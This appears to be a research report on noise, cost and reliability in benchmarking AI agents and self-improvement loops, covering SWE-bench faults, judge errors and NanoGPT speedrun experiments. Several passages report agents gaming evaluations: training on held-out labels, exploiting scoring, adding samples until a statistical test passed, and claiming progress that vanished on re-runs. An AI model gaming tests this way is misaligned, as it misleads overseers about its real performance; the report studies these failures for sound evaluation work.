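The computers that run a benchmark can add noise to its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Engineers kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only how strictly the system enforced limits on memory and processing power. The score was six points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Up to three times the recommended resources, the main effect of looser limits was fewer crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with approaches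 that the limits had ruled out. On one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science tools, which uses up the memory under tight limits before they write any code.

SWE-bench was less sensitive. Over 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Suppose a loop tests a worthless edit to an agent whose score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and the new version happens to run with the extra memory. With one run of each version, a test at the 5 percent level would wrongly accept the edit about 11 percent of the time. With 36 runs of each, it would do so 99 percent of the time, because more runs reduce the noise but not the effect of the extra memory.

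Running both versions side by side on the same machines avoids most of this, but reusing the old version's stored scores to save attempts does not. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, although they did not measure the effect. They advise scepticism about leads of under three points on public leaderboards unless the set-ups match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the same method to set resource limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours per task. They also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, some of which gave erratic results or had misleading instructions.

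Faults in the tasks are harder to fix by matching set-ups. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4 percent had serious faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve. In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected working solutions. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, so a solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that was missing from the description. The description of one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, covers one bug, but its tests cover three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but not the other two.

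The audit covered problems that had already proved difficult, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Still, the 82 faulty problems it found (59.4 percent of 138) are 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before the audit. OpenAI also found evidence that models had trained on some of the solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that requires a name it could not have guessed, so some further gains could come from memory.

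SWE-bench Pro, a successor meant to be sounder, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. According to a blog post by the software company Hyrax, *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), the audit covered the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark in July 2026.

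Broken tasks do less harm to a self-improvement loop if every version of the agent fails them. If 30 percent of tasks are always failed, the loop needs about 1.4 times as many attempts to detect the same improvement on the working ones. A test that rewards the wrong thing does more harm. For example, an edit that makes an agent better at guessing hidden function names raises the score on every run, so the loop will keep it.

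Automated judges add their own errors. When engineers checked 300 of EvoWeb's browser tests, they agreed with the judging model on 87.7 percent. On tests of whether new features worked with old ones, the judge gave an average mark of 0.77 and the engineers gave 0.72. Nukrai and colleagues also re-scored every run with three other judges. Absolute grades shifted, but each judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of models, so comparisons between models were more stable than the grades.

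### Rule-breaking and changing conditions

Agents can also produce high scores by breaking the rules of a task. In the main flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs did so. Five trained their model on the labelled flights meant only for checking results, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict one at a time. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores. Removing all ten runs lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but left the gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages almost unchanged.

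A loop that looks for the highest score is therefore especially likely to pick a run that broke the rules. If it drew runs at random from this experiment and kept the best one, the chance of picking a rule-breaking run would reach 50% after about 31 runs and keep rising with more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a similar case from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. METR found that o3 had exploited the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, and that counting those attempts as successes would have put its score well above that of human experts.

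Some of this is preventable. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) found that stronger models exploited visible test labels more often, and that explicitly telling them not to mostly stopped it. The flight-delay researchers suggest hiding the labels behind a program that returns only a score. They note that the runs that trained on extra labels may have made real gains, since they had more data from the same year as the test flights. These runs still scored well above the rule-abiding ones on flights from the following year. For a self-improvement loop, though, an agent using data it was told to leave alone is different from an agent finding a better training method, and the score does not distinguish the two.

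Even gains made within the rules can depend on the test data. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the million test flights came from the same year. When the researchers applied 446 rule-abiding programs to a million flights from 2007, the average gain over the starting program fell by about two-thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. None of the programs scored below the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 did on the 2007 flights. In the main experiment, the rank correlation between programs' scores on the tuning flights and on unseen 2006 flights was 0.99. Across all the programs, the correlation between the 2006 and 2007 test scores within a pairing was only 0.38. More 2006 flights would have made the choice of program more precise for 2006 but hardly better for 2007.

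## What longer tasks do to the cost of testing

The sample sizes in the previous sections are numbers of attempts, but one attempt can cost a third of a cent or several hundred dollars. As agents improve and their tests get longer, each attempt costs more, takes longer, and is harder to judge, and testers run short of tasks.

### Human time and agent time

Researchers usually describe a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's time horizon, for instance, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. An agent's costs depend on how many tokens it reads and writes, how many tools it calls and how long it occupies a machine, none of which closely tracks human time.

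Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, sorted 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time, from under five minutes to over two hours. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. In a trial with tasks from all four groups, nine inexpensive models made 1,322 attempts at a total cost of $4.26, about a third of a cent each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, use more than 20 million tokens on simple decisions. In the paper's main example, an agent takes 98 actions in only 22 minutes. An agent that keeps failing can need 80 operations for a task that should take 20.

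The number of tokens can grow faster than the number of steps. In a simple harness, like the two that Bjarnason and colleagues used, the model rereads the whole conversation at every step, so an attempt with twice as many steps requires roughly four times as much reading. Discounts for stored text lower the cost of this rereading, and harnesses that shorten the history reduce the amount.

### The price of an attempt

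*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compiled costs from the leaderboard, and the median cost per task ranged from $0.18 on a set of programming-contest problems to $3.26 on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. On that sample, the cheapest agent cost $0.08 per task and the most expensive cost $32, so the choice of model and harness can affect cost more than the task does.

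Benchmarks of research work cost far more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects the figures. In PaperBench, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1, each paper costs about $400 in model use and $66 in grading, and a full evaluation costs about $9,500. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each of 75 data-science competitions. One pass with o1-preview costs about $5,500, half of it for the GPUs. METR's RE-Bench gives an agent up to eight hours on one to six high-end GPUs for each of seven machine-learning research problems. One pass costs $140 to $840 for the GPUs alone.

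| Benchmark | Tasks | Time per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 39,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 1,117 across nine benchmarks | varies | $1.84 | $72,000 |
| RE-Bench (GPUs only) | 7 | up to 8 hours | $20–120 | $0.8–4.7 million |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 24 hours | $73 | $2.9 million |
| PaperBench | 20 | 12 hours | $475 | $18.6 million |

The last column gives the cost, for each system, of detecting a one-point gain at a pass rate of 50 percent. Testing the old version as well doubles that cost, and pairing the two versions' results at a correlation of 0.5 then halves the doubled cost.

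A loop with a 3 percent hit rate and 80 percent power tests about 42 candidates for every improvement it confirms. Confirming a one-point improvement without pairing would therefore cost about $6 million at the leaderboard's average price and about $1.6 billion at PaperBench's. For comparison, the Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million.

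The PaperBench figure overstates the cost in one respect. The benchmark gives partial credit, and graded scores need fewer attempts than pass-or-fail results because they vary less. If its scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of the 0.5 of a coin toss, testing a single edit would still take about 1,570 attempts per version, or 78 at each paper, and cost about $745,000.

### Waiting for the result

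Testers can run attempts side by side, so with enough machines a test takes little longer than its longest attempt. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading it over hundreds of virtual machines, but this does not shorten the individual attempts. On MLE-bench, finishing 39,200 attempts in a day would take 39,200 GPUs, and a thousand GPUs would need about 39 days. Even with unlimited GPUs, a loop that tests each change this way before building on it could complete only one round a day. As with autoresearch, a faster language model would help little, because training takes much of the time.

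Access to the model can also limit how many attempts run at once. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside evaluators often share a single connection with a usage cap, and some now get days instead of weeks to test a model before release. A developer testing its own system avoids the shared connection but still needs the computing power.

When an evaluation budget runs out partway, the long tasks can go untested. Khanal and colleagues found that models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks and before reaching the long ones, which inflated their pass rates by up to 15 percent. A self-improvement loop with the same fault would favour changes that help on short tasks.

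### Judging long work

A short coding task is graded by a few automated tests, but a replicated paper contains hundreds of separate results, many of them partly right. PaperBench grades its 20 papers against 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper. Grading costs $66 per paper with o3-mini as the judge and would cost about $830 with the larger o1, twice what it costs to run the agent. OpenAI also offers a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of an attempt and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but it doesn't check that the code produces the paper's results.

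Cheating makes success harder to define. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Running more attempts would not narrow this range, because the estimates differ in how they score cheating.

### Are longer tasks noisier?

Khanal and colleagues' experiment tests Bjarnason and colleagues' conjecture that longer attempts vary more. Ten models attempted each of the 396 tasks three times. For each model, the researchers divided the variance of its results on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter groups. The ratio was between 2.4 and 2.6 for the four strongest models and between 0.26 and 1.26 for the other six. The researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability, since weak models fail long tasks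 almost every time and so their results on those tasks vary little.

Pass rates alone explain nearly all of this, because a pass-or-fail result with pass rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9 percent of the shorter tasks and 83.2 percent of the longer ones, which implies a ratio of 2.4, and the measured ratio was 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, which fell from 72.7 to 48.8 percent, the implied and measured ratios are both 1.26. The study therefore shows that the models failed longer tasks more often. It is plausible but unproven that length itself also makes agents more erratic. To test this, researchers would have to compare short and long tasks with the same pass rate and count how often repeated attempts at the same task give different results.

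Greater variance can even reduce the number of attempts a loop needs to test a strong agent. If a change multiplies the odds of success by the same small factor on short and long tasks, detecting it takes about 2.4 times as many attempts at MiniMax's pass rate on the shorter tasks as at its pass rate on the longer ones.

Whether testing on longer tasks saves money depends on how the cost of an attempt grows with its length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake at every step, and an edit removes 5 percent of those mistakes. If the agent passes 94 percent of short tasks, it will pass half of the tasks that are 11 times as long. Detecting the improvement takes about 105,000 attempts per version on the short tasks and about 13,000 on the long ones, but the long tasks take 40 percent more steps in total. If the cost of an attempt grows with the square of its number of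 steps, as it does when the model rereads everything at each step, testing on the long tasks costs about 16 times as much.

Real agents fit this model only roughly. In Khanal and colleagues' data, Mistral Nemo passed 12 percent of medium-length tasks, whereas a constant rate of mistakes would have produced about 29 percent. Scores on document-processing tasks, however, barely changed with length.

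### Running out of long tasks

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. MLE-bench has 75, PaperBench 20 and RE-Bench 7. If scores vary across tasks as much as in Miller's example, even unlimited repeats of each task could not reliably detect a gain smaller than about 9 points on MLE-bench, 18 on PaperBench or 31 on RE-Bench. These limits would be lower when comparing two versions that differ by a small edit.

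METR's time-horizon suite is the clearest measured example of how longer tasks make testing harder. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half, so estimating it requires tasks near and beyond that length. According to METR's May 2026 update, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, and the interval for its horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of more than two doublings. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. A self-improvement loop that relied on it would struggle to confirm even a large improvement to such a model, let alone a one-point gain.

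New long tasks are expensive to make. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Agents would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred tasks made this way would cost $5 million to $10 million before any agent attempted one.

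### Why agent benchmarks shrink so little

Evaluators can save money by dropping most of a benchmark's tasks and checking that the rest still rank models in the same order. This works well for static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions without using tools. The Hugging Face article cites Perlitz and colleagues, who preserved nearly the same ranking on HELM, a large collection of such tests, with 100 to 200 times less computing. Other researchers estimated MMLU scores from 100 of its 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2 percent.

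The article puts the limit on shrinking agent benchmarks at a factor of 2 to 3.5, based on Ndzomga's work. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts had solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish agents. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, shrinking the benchmarks by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, whereas for random subsets of the same size it fell as low as 0.54.

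Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink than static ones, partly because they are smaller. Static benchmarks contain thousands of overlapping questions, while the sample of SWE-bench Verified has only 50 tasks and cannot be cut a hundredfold. Agent tasks are also poor substitutes for one another. Across Ndzomga's eight benchmarks, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Results also depend on the harness. The share of the variation in full scores that a subset of tasks could predict fell from 90 percent to 65 percent when Ndzomga tested agents whose harness had not been used to choose the subset.

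Some newer benchmarks can be cut further. On the benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a subset with 17 percent of the runs almost preserved the ranking. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a subset of 50 out of 295 tasks for one benchmark, but another benchmark needed 52 of its 63 tasks. According to the Hugging Face article, there is no general method for reducing benchmarks whose tasks involve training models. One example it gives is The Well, a collection of physics simulations, where testing a new model design takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each.

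These savings apply to leaderboards, which compare very different agents, whereas an improvement loop compares two versions that are almost the same. At best, Ndzomga's method still put about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order when the harness was new, and close pairs are presumably the easiest to reverse.

The filter helps a loop to some extent, because results on tasks with pass rates near 50 percent carry more information about small improvements. Suppose an agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, and information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Tasks in the 30-to-70 percent band then make up 40 percent of the total and carry about 57 percent of the information. Using only those tasks, a loop could detect the same small improvement with about 30 percent fewer attempts, while a leaderboard that kept 40 percent of its tasks would save 60 percent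 of its attempts.

Adding tasks also does little to show whether an improvement carries over to another harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how well rankings would hold up on new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves, across harnesses, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even infinitely many more tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by no more than about 0.10. A loop that retrains a model and tests it in one harness could therefore keep weights that help only in that harness. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, and that careful allocation could cut costs by up to 83 percent. These projections are for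 broad rankings of models, so a loop that tunes a coding agent would gain less from tests of customer service.

### Falling prices, growing tasks

Token prices have fallen quickly for a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a fall of five to ten times a year in 2025, and Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen about thirteen times a year since 2023. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates a much slower fall. Across 21,024 posted prices, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10 to 59 percent, and did not fall at all in the last seven months. The studies cover different periods, and the faster estimates follow the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole market.

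Neither kind of estimate gives the price that applies to an improvement loop. In Zhu's data, the whole decline came from better models entering the market at about the same prices as the models they surpassed. The price of any one model fell only about 7 percent a year. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps the same underlying model, would get roughly that discount. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, so switching to each new model may bring no discount at all.

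Longer tasks also use more tokens, so the relevant cost is that of a whole attempt. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task at constant quality but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. Three versions of the index gave annual changes between −0.48 and +0.79 on a logarithmic scale, and every interval included zero. One reason is that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to earlier months. The counts cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, too few to test it.

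Whether longer tasks make each attempt more expensive depends largely on how fast token prices fall. The length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time they take humans, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth each year. If tokens per attempt grew in proportion, the cost of an attempt would roughly double every year with a 40 percent annual fall in token prices. With a five- to tenfold annual fall, the cost would drop by between a third and two thirds each year. Recent doublings have been faster, which would push costs up further, but Khanal and colleagues' tool-call counts suggest that token use does not grow in proportion to human time. Cheaper tokens also would not reduce some costs, such as the GPUs that account for half of MLE-bench's price.

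## What running improvement loops have spent on testing, and what noise did to them

People running improvement loops have rarely tested as carefully as the sample-size formulas recommend. In several cases, though, someone later repeated the experiments many times to see which gains were real. The best-measured case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

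### The speedrun and its rule

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, reaches 3.28 on unseen text. Each record builds on the code of earlier ones, so the community is running an improvement loop. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Recent gains have been small, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by one of the contributors, lists 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

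The final loss varies from run to run, so a recipe that falls just short of the target will sometimes appear to reach it. The *modded nanogpt* rules therefore require enough run logs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the mean loss is 3.28 or lower. A recipe whose true mean was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 100 tries.

Under this rule, noise lengthens training, because a recipe needs some extra training to beat the target by the margin required to pass. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a contestant who runs a recipe 32 times instead of eight can pass with about half the margin and a slightly shorter training schedule.

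The significance test covers the loss but not the speed, which depends on the machine. Contributors handle this with a paired comparison, timing the old and new code on the same machine. In an example that METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the new contributor's machine the record-holding code took 86.74 seconds and the new version took 86.22. The new version would have looked slower against the official time. The project instead subtracted the 0.52-second improvement from the old record and recorded 85.58 seconds.

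A remaining weakness is that contestants choose how many runs to make and which logs to post, as Zanolini and Le (2026) point out in *Who Moved the Frontier?* Someone who ran a borderline recipe many times and posted the best batch could pass by luck. Zanolini and Le do not claim that anyone has done this.

### What survived when METR re-ran the agents' work

In July 2026 METR published a study of what AI agents could add to the speedrun. It measured an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

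METR started six agents, each running a different model, from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 on model use and GPUs over five days, and had constant access to four machines with eight H100s each. It could time a solution as often as it liked. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm the promising ones with eight.

Most of the agents spent about 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments. METR attributes much of this to its own set-up, because agents with constant access to 32 GPUs ran many experiments they probably did not need.

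Afterwards METR re-ran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times, along with the top three solutions for each $500 spent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported steady progress, but the final versions they produced were no faster than the starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a gain of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The expenditure horizons were $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

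The eight-run check failed to prevent this because the agents applied it to so many candidates. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, and among hundreds of near-identical solutions, some will score well by luck even when averaged over eight runs.

Some gains that survived the re-runs were still of little use. One of GPT-5.5's edits froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, and one of Opus 4.8's kept training until the loss reached the target. The speedrun's maintainer judged both too brittle to accept. He would have accepted changes that accounted for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs," but he liked a few changes, including an overhaul of data loading in GPT-5.5's version.

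### What the same progress costs people

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. Together, the six records took 142 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised the estimates because they were well below what the contributors reported. The corrected estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

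The estimated human cost of a 1 percent improvement held steady while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out much of the background thinking and published research behind some records. The agents' horizons depend heavily on this estimate. If a 1 percent improvement cost a human $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400.

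The two contributors spent little on testing, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each had paid or received about $3,000 to $4,000 for GPU time across all their records, or around $300 a record. At the wage METR used, the labour behind an average record cost about $3,500, so computing was under a tenth of the total cost, compared with 70 to 90 percent for the agents. Both contributors ran most of their experiments on a single GPU and used a full machine only for final checks.

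Their hit rate was still low. One contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and the only one that worked cut training time by 3.1 percent. That is about the same hit rate as in the autoresearch experiments, but the improvement was several times larger and much easier to confirm.

METR's results are also evidence against testing as the main limit, at least on a problem where one test takes a minute and a half. METR expects that a more economical set-up would have cut the agents' bills without raising the best speedup they reached, so a shortage of tests did not hold them back.

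### Ten thousand runs, then 18 models

The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a different track of the speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that updates the model's weights), its settings and the initial weights. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the same loss of 3.28. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, one on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. That averages 1.4 GPU-hours per run, or about ten minutes on a machine with eight GPUs.

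Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the then-current human record of 2,990. The agents could read human contestants' submissions and borrowed heavily from them. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or stop one from breaking the rules. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point.

Late in the project, the agents removed components from their best recipes one at a time to see which still helped. These pruning rounds took about 5 percent of all runs. The most thorough one saved about 20 steps by removing harmful parts and retuning some settings, so the recipe had included changes that made it worse. Some of these may have been accepted by luck, and others may have helped at first but stopped helping as the rest of the recipe changed.

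Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, reports a larger experiment with 153 runs across 18 models. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days. In earlier experiments, some models had kept adding samples until they passed the statistical test or had stopped training runs too early, so this time the agents could not change the test. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with fixed random seeds, and a locked script accepted the claim only if the mean loss was below 3.27859.

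Prime Intellect estimates that a recipe has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing this test by luck alone, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. That chance applies to each claim separately, so an agent that submits many borderline recipes is more likely to get one through. The test is stricter than the public leaderboard's, which had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps. The same recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass here.

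The best recipe came from Claude Fable 5, which cut the steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record by then was 2,600, so it had closed 82 percent of the gap. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the scores after one day and at the end:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
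| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

The recipes passed a strict test, but the ranking of models is less certain. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so each model's result partly reflects luck in the chosen run. The runs also differed in length, with Fable 5's lasting nearly nine days and GPT-5.5's about one. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance, but Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could easily change places.

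### Handling noise as a research skill

Prime Intellect reports that nearly all the models found similar ideas but differed in how well they ran experiments. Noise and errors hurt these agents mainly by making them reject good ideas. Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after a bad result on one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea did not work. Grok 4.5 abandoned one useful technique twice because of its own bugs.

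Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when it seemed worthwhile. They also retried failed changes after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt results individually but improved them when combined.

Prime Intellect gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs tended to rank near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the loss much less than changing the seed did. By comparing recipes on a shared seed (a paired comparison), those agents could detect smaller differences without using more compute.

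This suggests that the brake weakens as agents improve, because a better agent gets more information from the same number of tests. It does not show that careful measurement caused the better results, since more capable models are probably better at both measurement and research.

### Autoresearch and a renamed variable

Karpathy's autoresearch has a much looser acceptance rule. It keeps any edit that lowers the model's error, measured in bits per byte, after a single training run. Under the instructions reproduced in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent can edit the training script but not the evaluation code or the time limit, and most crashes count as failed experiments.

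Zanolini and Le tested a check of this kind on a small model of their own. They made an edit that only renamed a variable, which cannot improve the model, and compared one run of the edited code with one fresh run of the original. The check accepted the edit 8 times out of 20. With no margin and equal noise on both sides, an edit with no effect should pass half the time.

The standard deviation between runs averaged about 0.038 bits per byte across their recipes, but ranged from 0.011 to 0.112. An edit can change the noise as well as the score, so a recipe will sometimes win a one-run check because its results are more erratic. Karpathy's set-up may be less noisy than theirs, since they used a different small model on a single machine.

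A loop can reduce false acceptances by comparing each new run with the best score so far instead of running the old version again. If every one of 700 edits were worthless, only about six would set a new best by chance. But the stored best would then be, by luck, about three standard deviations better than the recipe's average. An edit that improved the recipe by one standard deviation would beat it only about 2 percent of the time, so the loop would appear to have run out of improvements even while it was rejecting real ones.

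In Karpathy's experiment, testing on a larger model served as a second check, which about 20 of the 700 changes passed.

*AutoScientists* (2026), which describes teams of agents that run long series of experiments, uses a rule between these extremes. The loop accepts a change at once if it beats the current best by more than two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, and rejects a change that scores no better. It re-runs anything in between with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. The loop estimates the noise from pairs of runs of the same code, so it runs no experiments just to measure noise.

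This rule doubles the testing only for changes with small apparent gains, but it is still lenient. If the current best has a typical score, a worthless change passes about 26 percent of the time when that score is known exactly, and about 34 percent when it comes from a single run.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine in stages to avoid the cost of the full benchmarks. Each new agent first attempted ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified to show that it could still edit code. Those that passed attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140, for 200 in all. They chose the 40 percent threshold after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were.

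They report that one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and that model use cost a significant amount. Ndzomga compiled a median cost of $3.26 per task for a 50-task sample of the benchmark. At that rate, a 60-task test would cost about $200, and testing all 80 agents this way would cost about $16,000. This estimate excludes the longer tests and the work of writing the changes.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical run-to-run spread of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks. That is too much noise to confirm most single edits, but the whole improvement run raised the score by 30 points, about seven times the noise.

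The loop could also tolerate scoring errors, because a low score did not remove an agent from the archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both, whether their lower scores reflected worse performance or noise.

The clearest re-test used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the starting agent solved 14 percent and the best evolved agent solved 38 percent. Zhang and colleagues then ran both on the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 14.2 percent and the evolved agent 30.7 percent. The gain shrank by about a third, from 24 points to 16.5.

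Most of the gain was real. The evolved agent's 7-point drop is only slightly larger than the standard error of a 50-task score at that pass rate. Some drop is likely whenever the reported score is the best of many noisy ones, and the agent may also have adapted to the 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent evolved on SWE-bench with other underlying models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5 percent of 200 tasks, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. With o3-mini the scores were 33 and 23 percent. It also beat the starting agent on Polyglot, solving 28.9 percent of tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less convincingly to SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5 percent and the starting agent scored 20. If that test also had 200 tasks, an agent no better than the starting one would score that far ahead about 9 percent of the time.

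Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues have since built a successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also improves its own evaluators, the agents that score other agents' work. They found that a long search with a fixed evaluator stalled because, once the agents were strong enough, every candidate scored about the same. Evaluation accounts for almost all of the system's cost. The system replaces an evaluator only when a new one has the highest cautious estimate of accuracy (a lower confidence bound) on a fixed set of examples with known answers. It then erases all the old evaluator's scores and re-tests some of the earlier agents. When the researchers kept the old scores instead, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking.

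### AlphaEvolve and exact scores

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) mostly avoids noise because its scores can usually be computed exactly. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs the program and scores it, and the best programs guide the next round of proposals. One of its results is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. A computer can check exactly whether such a procedure gives the right product, and the number of multiplications is the same every time, so one test is enough to confirm even a small improvement.

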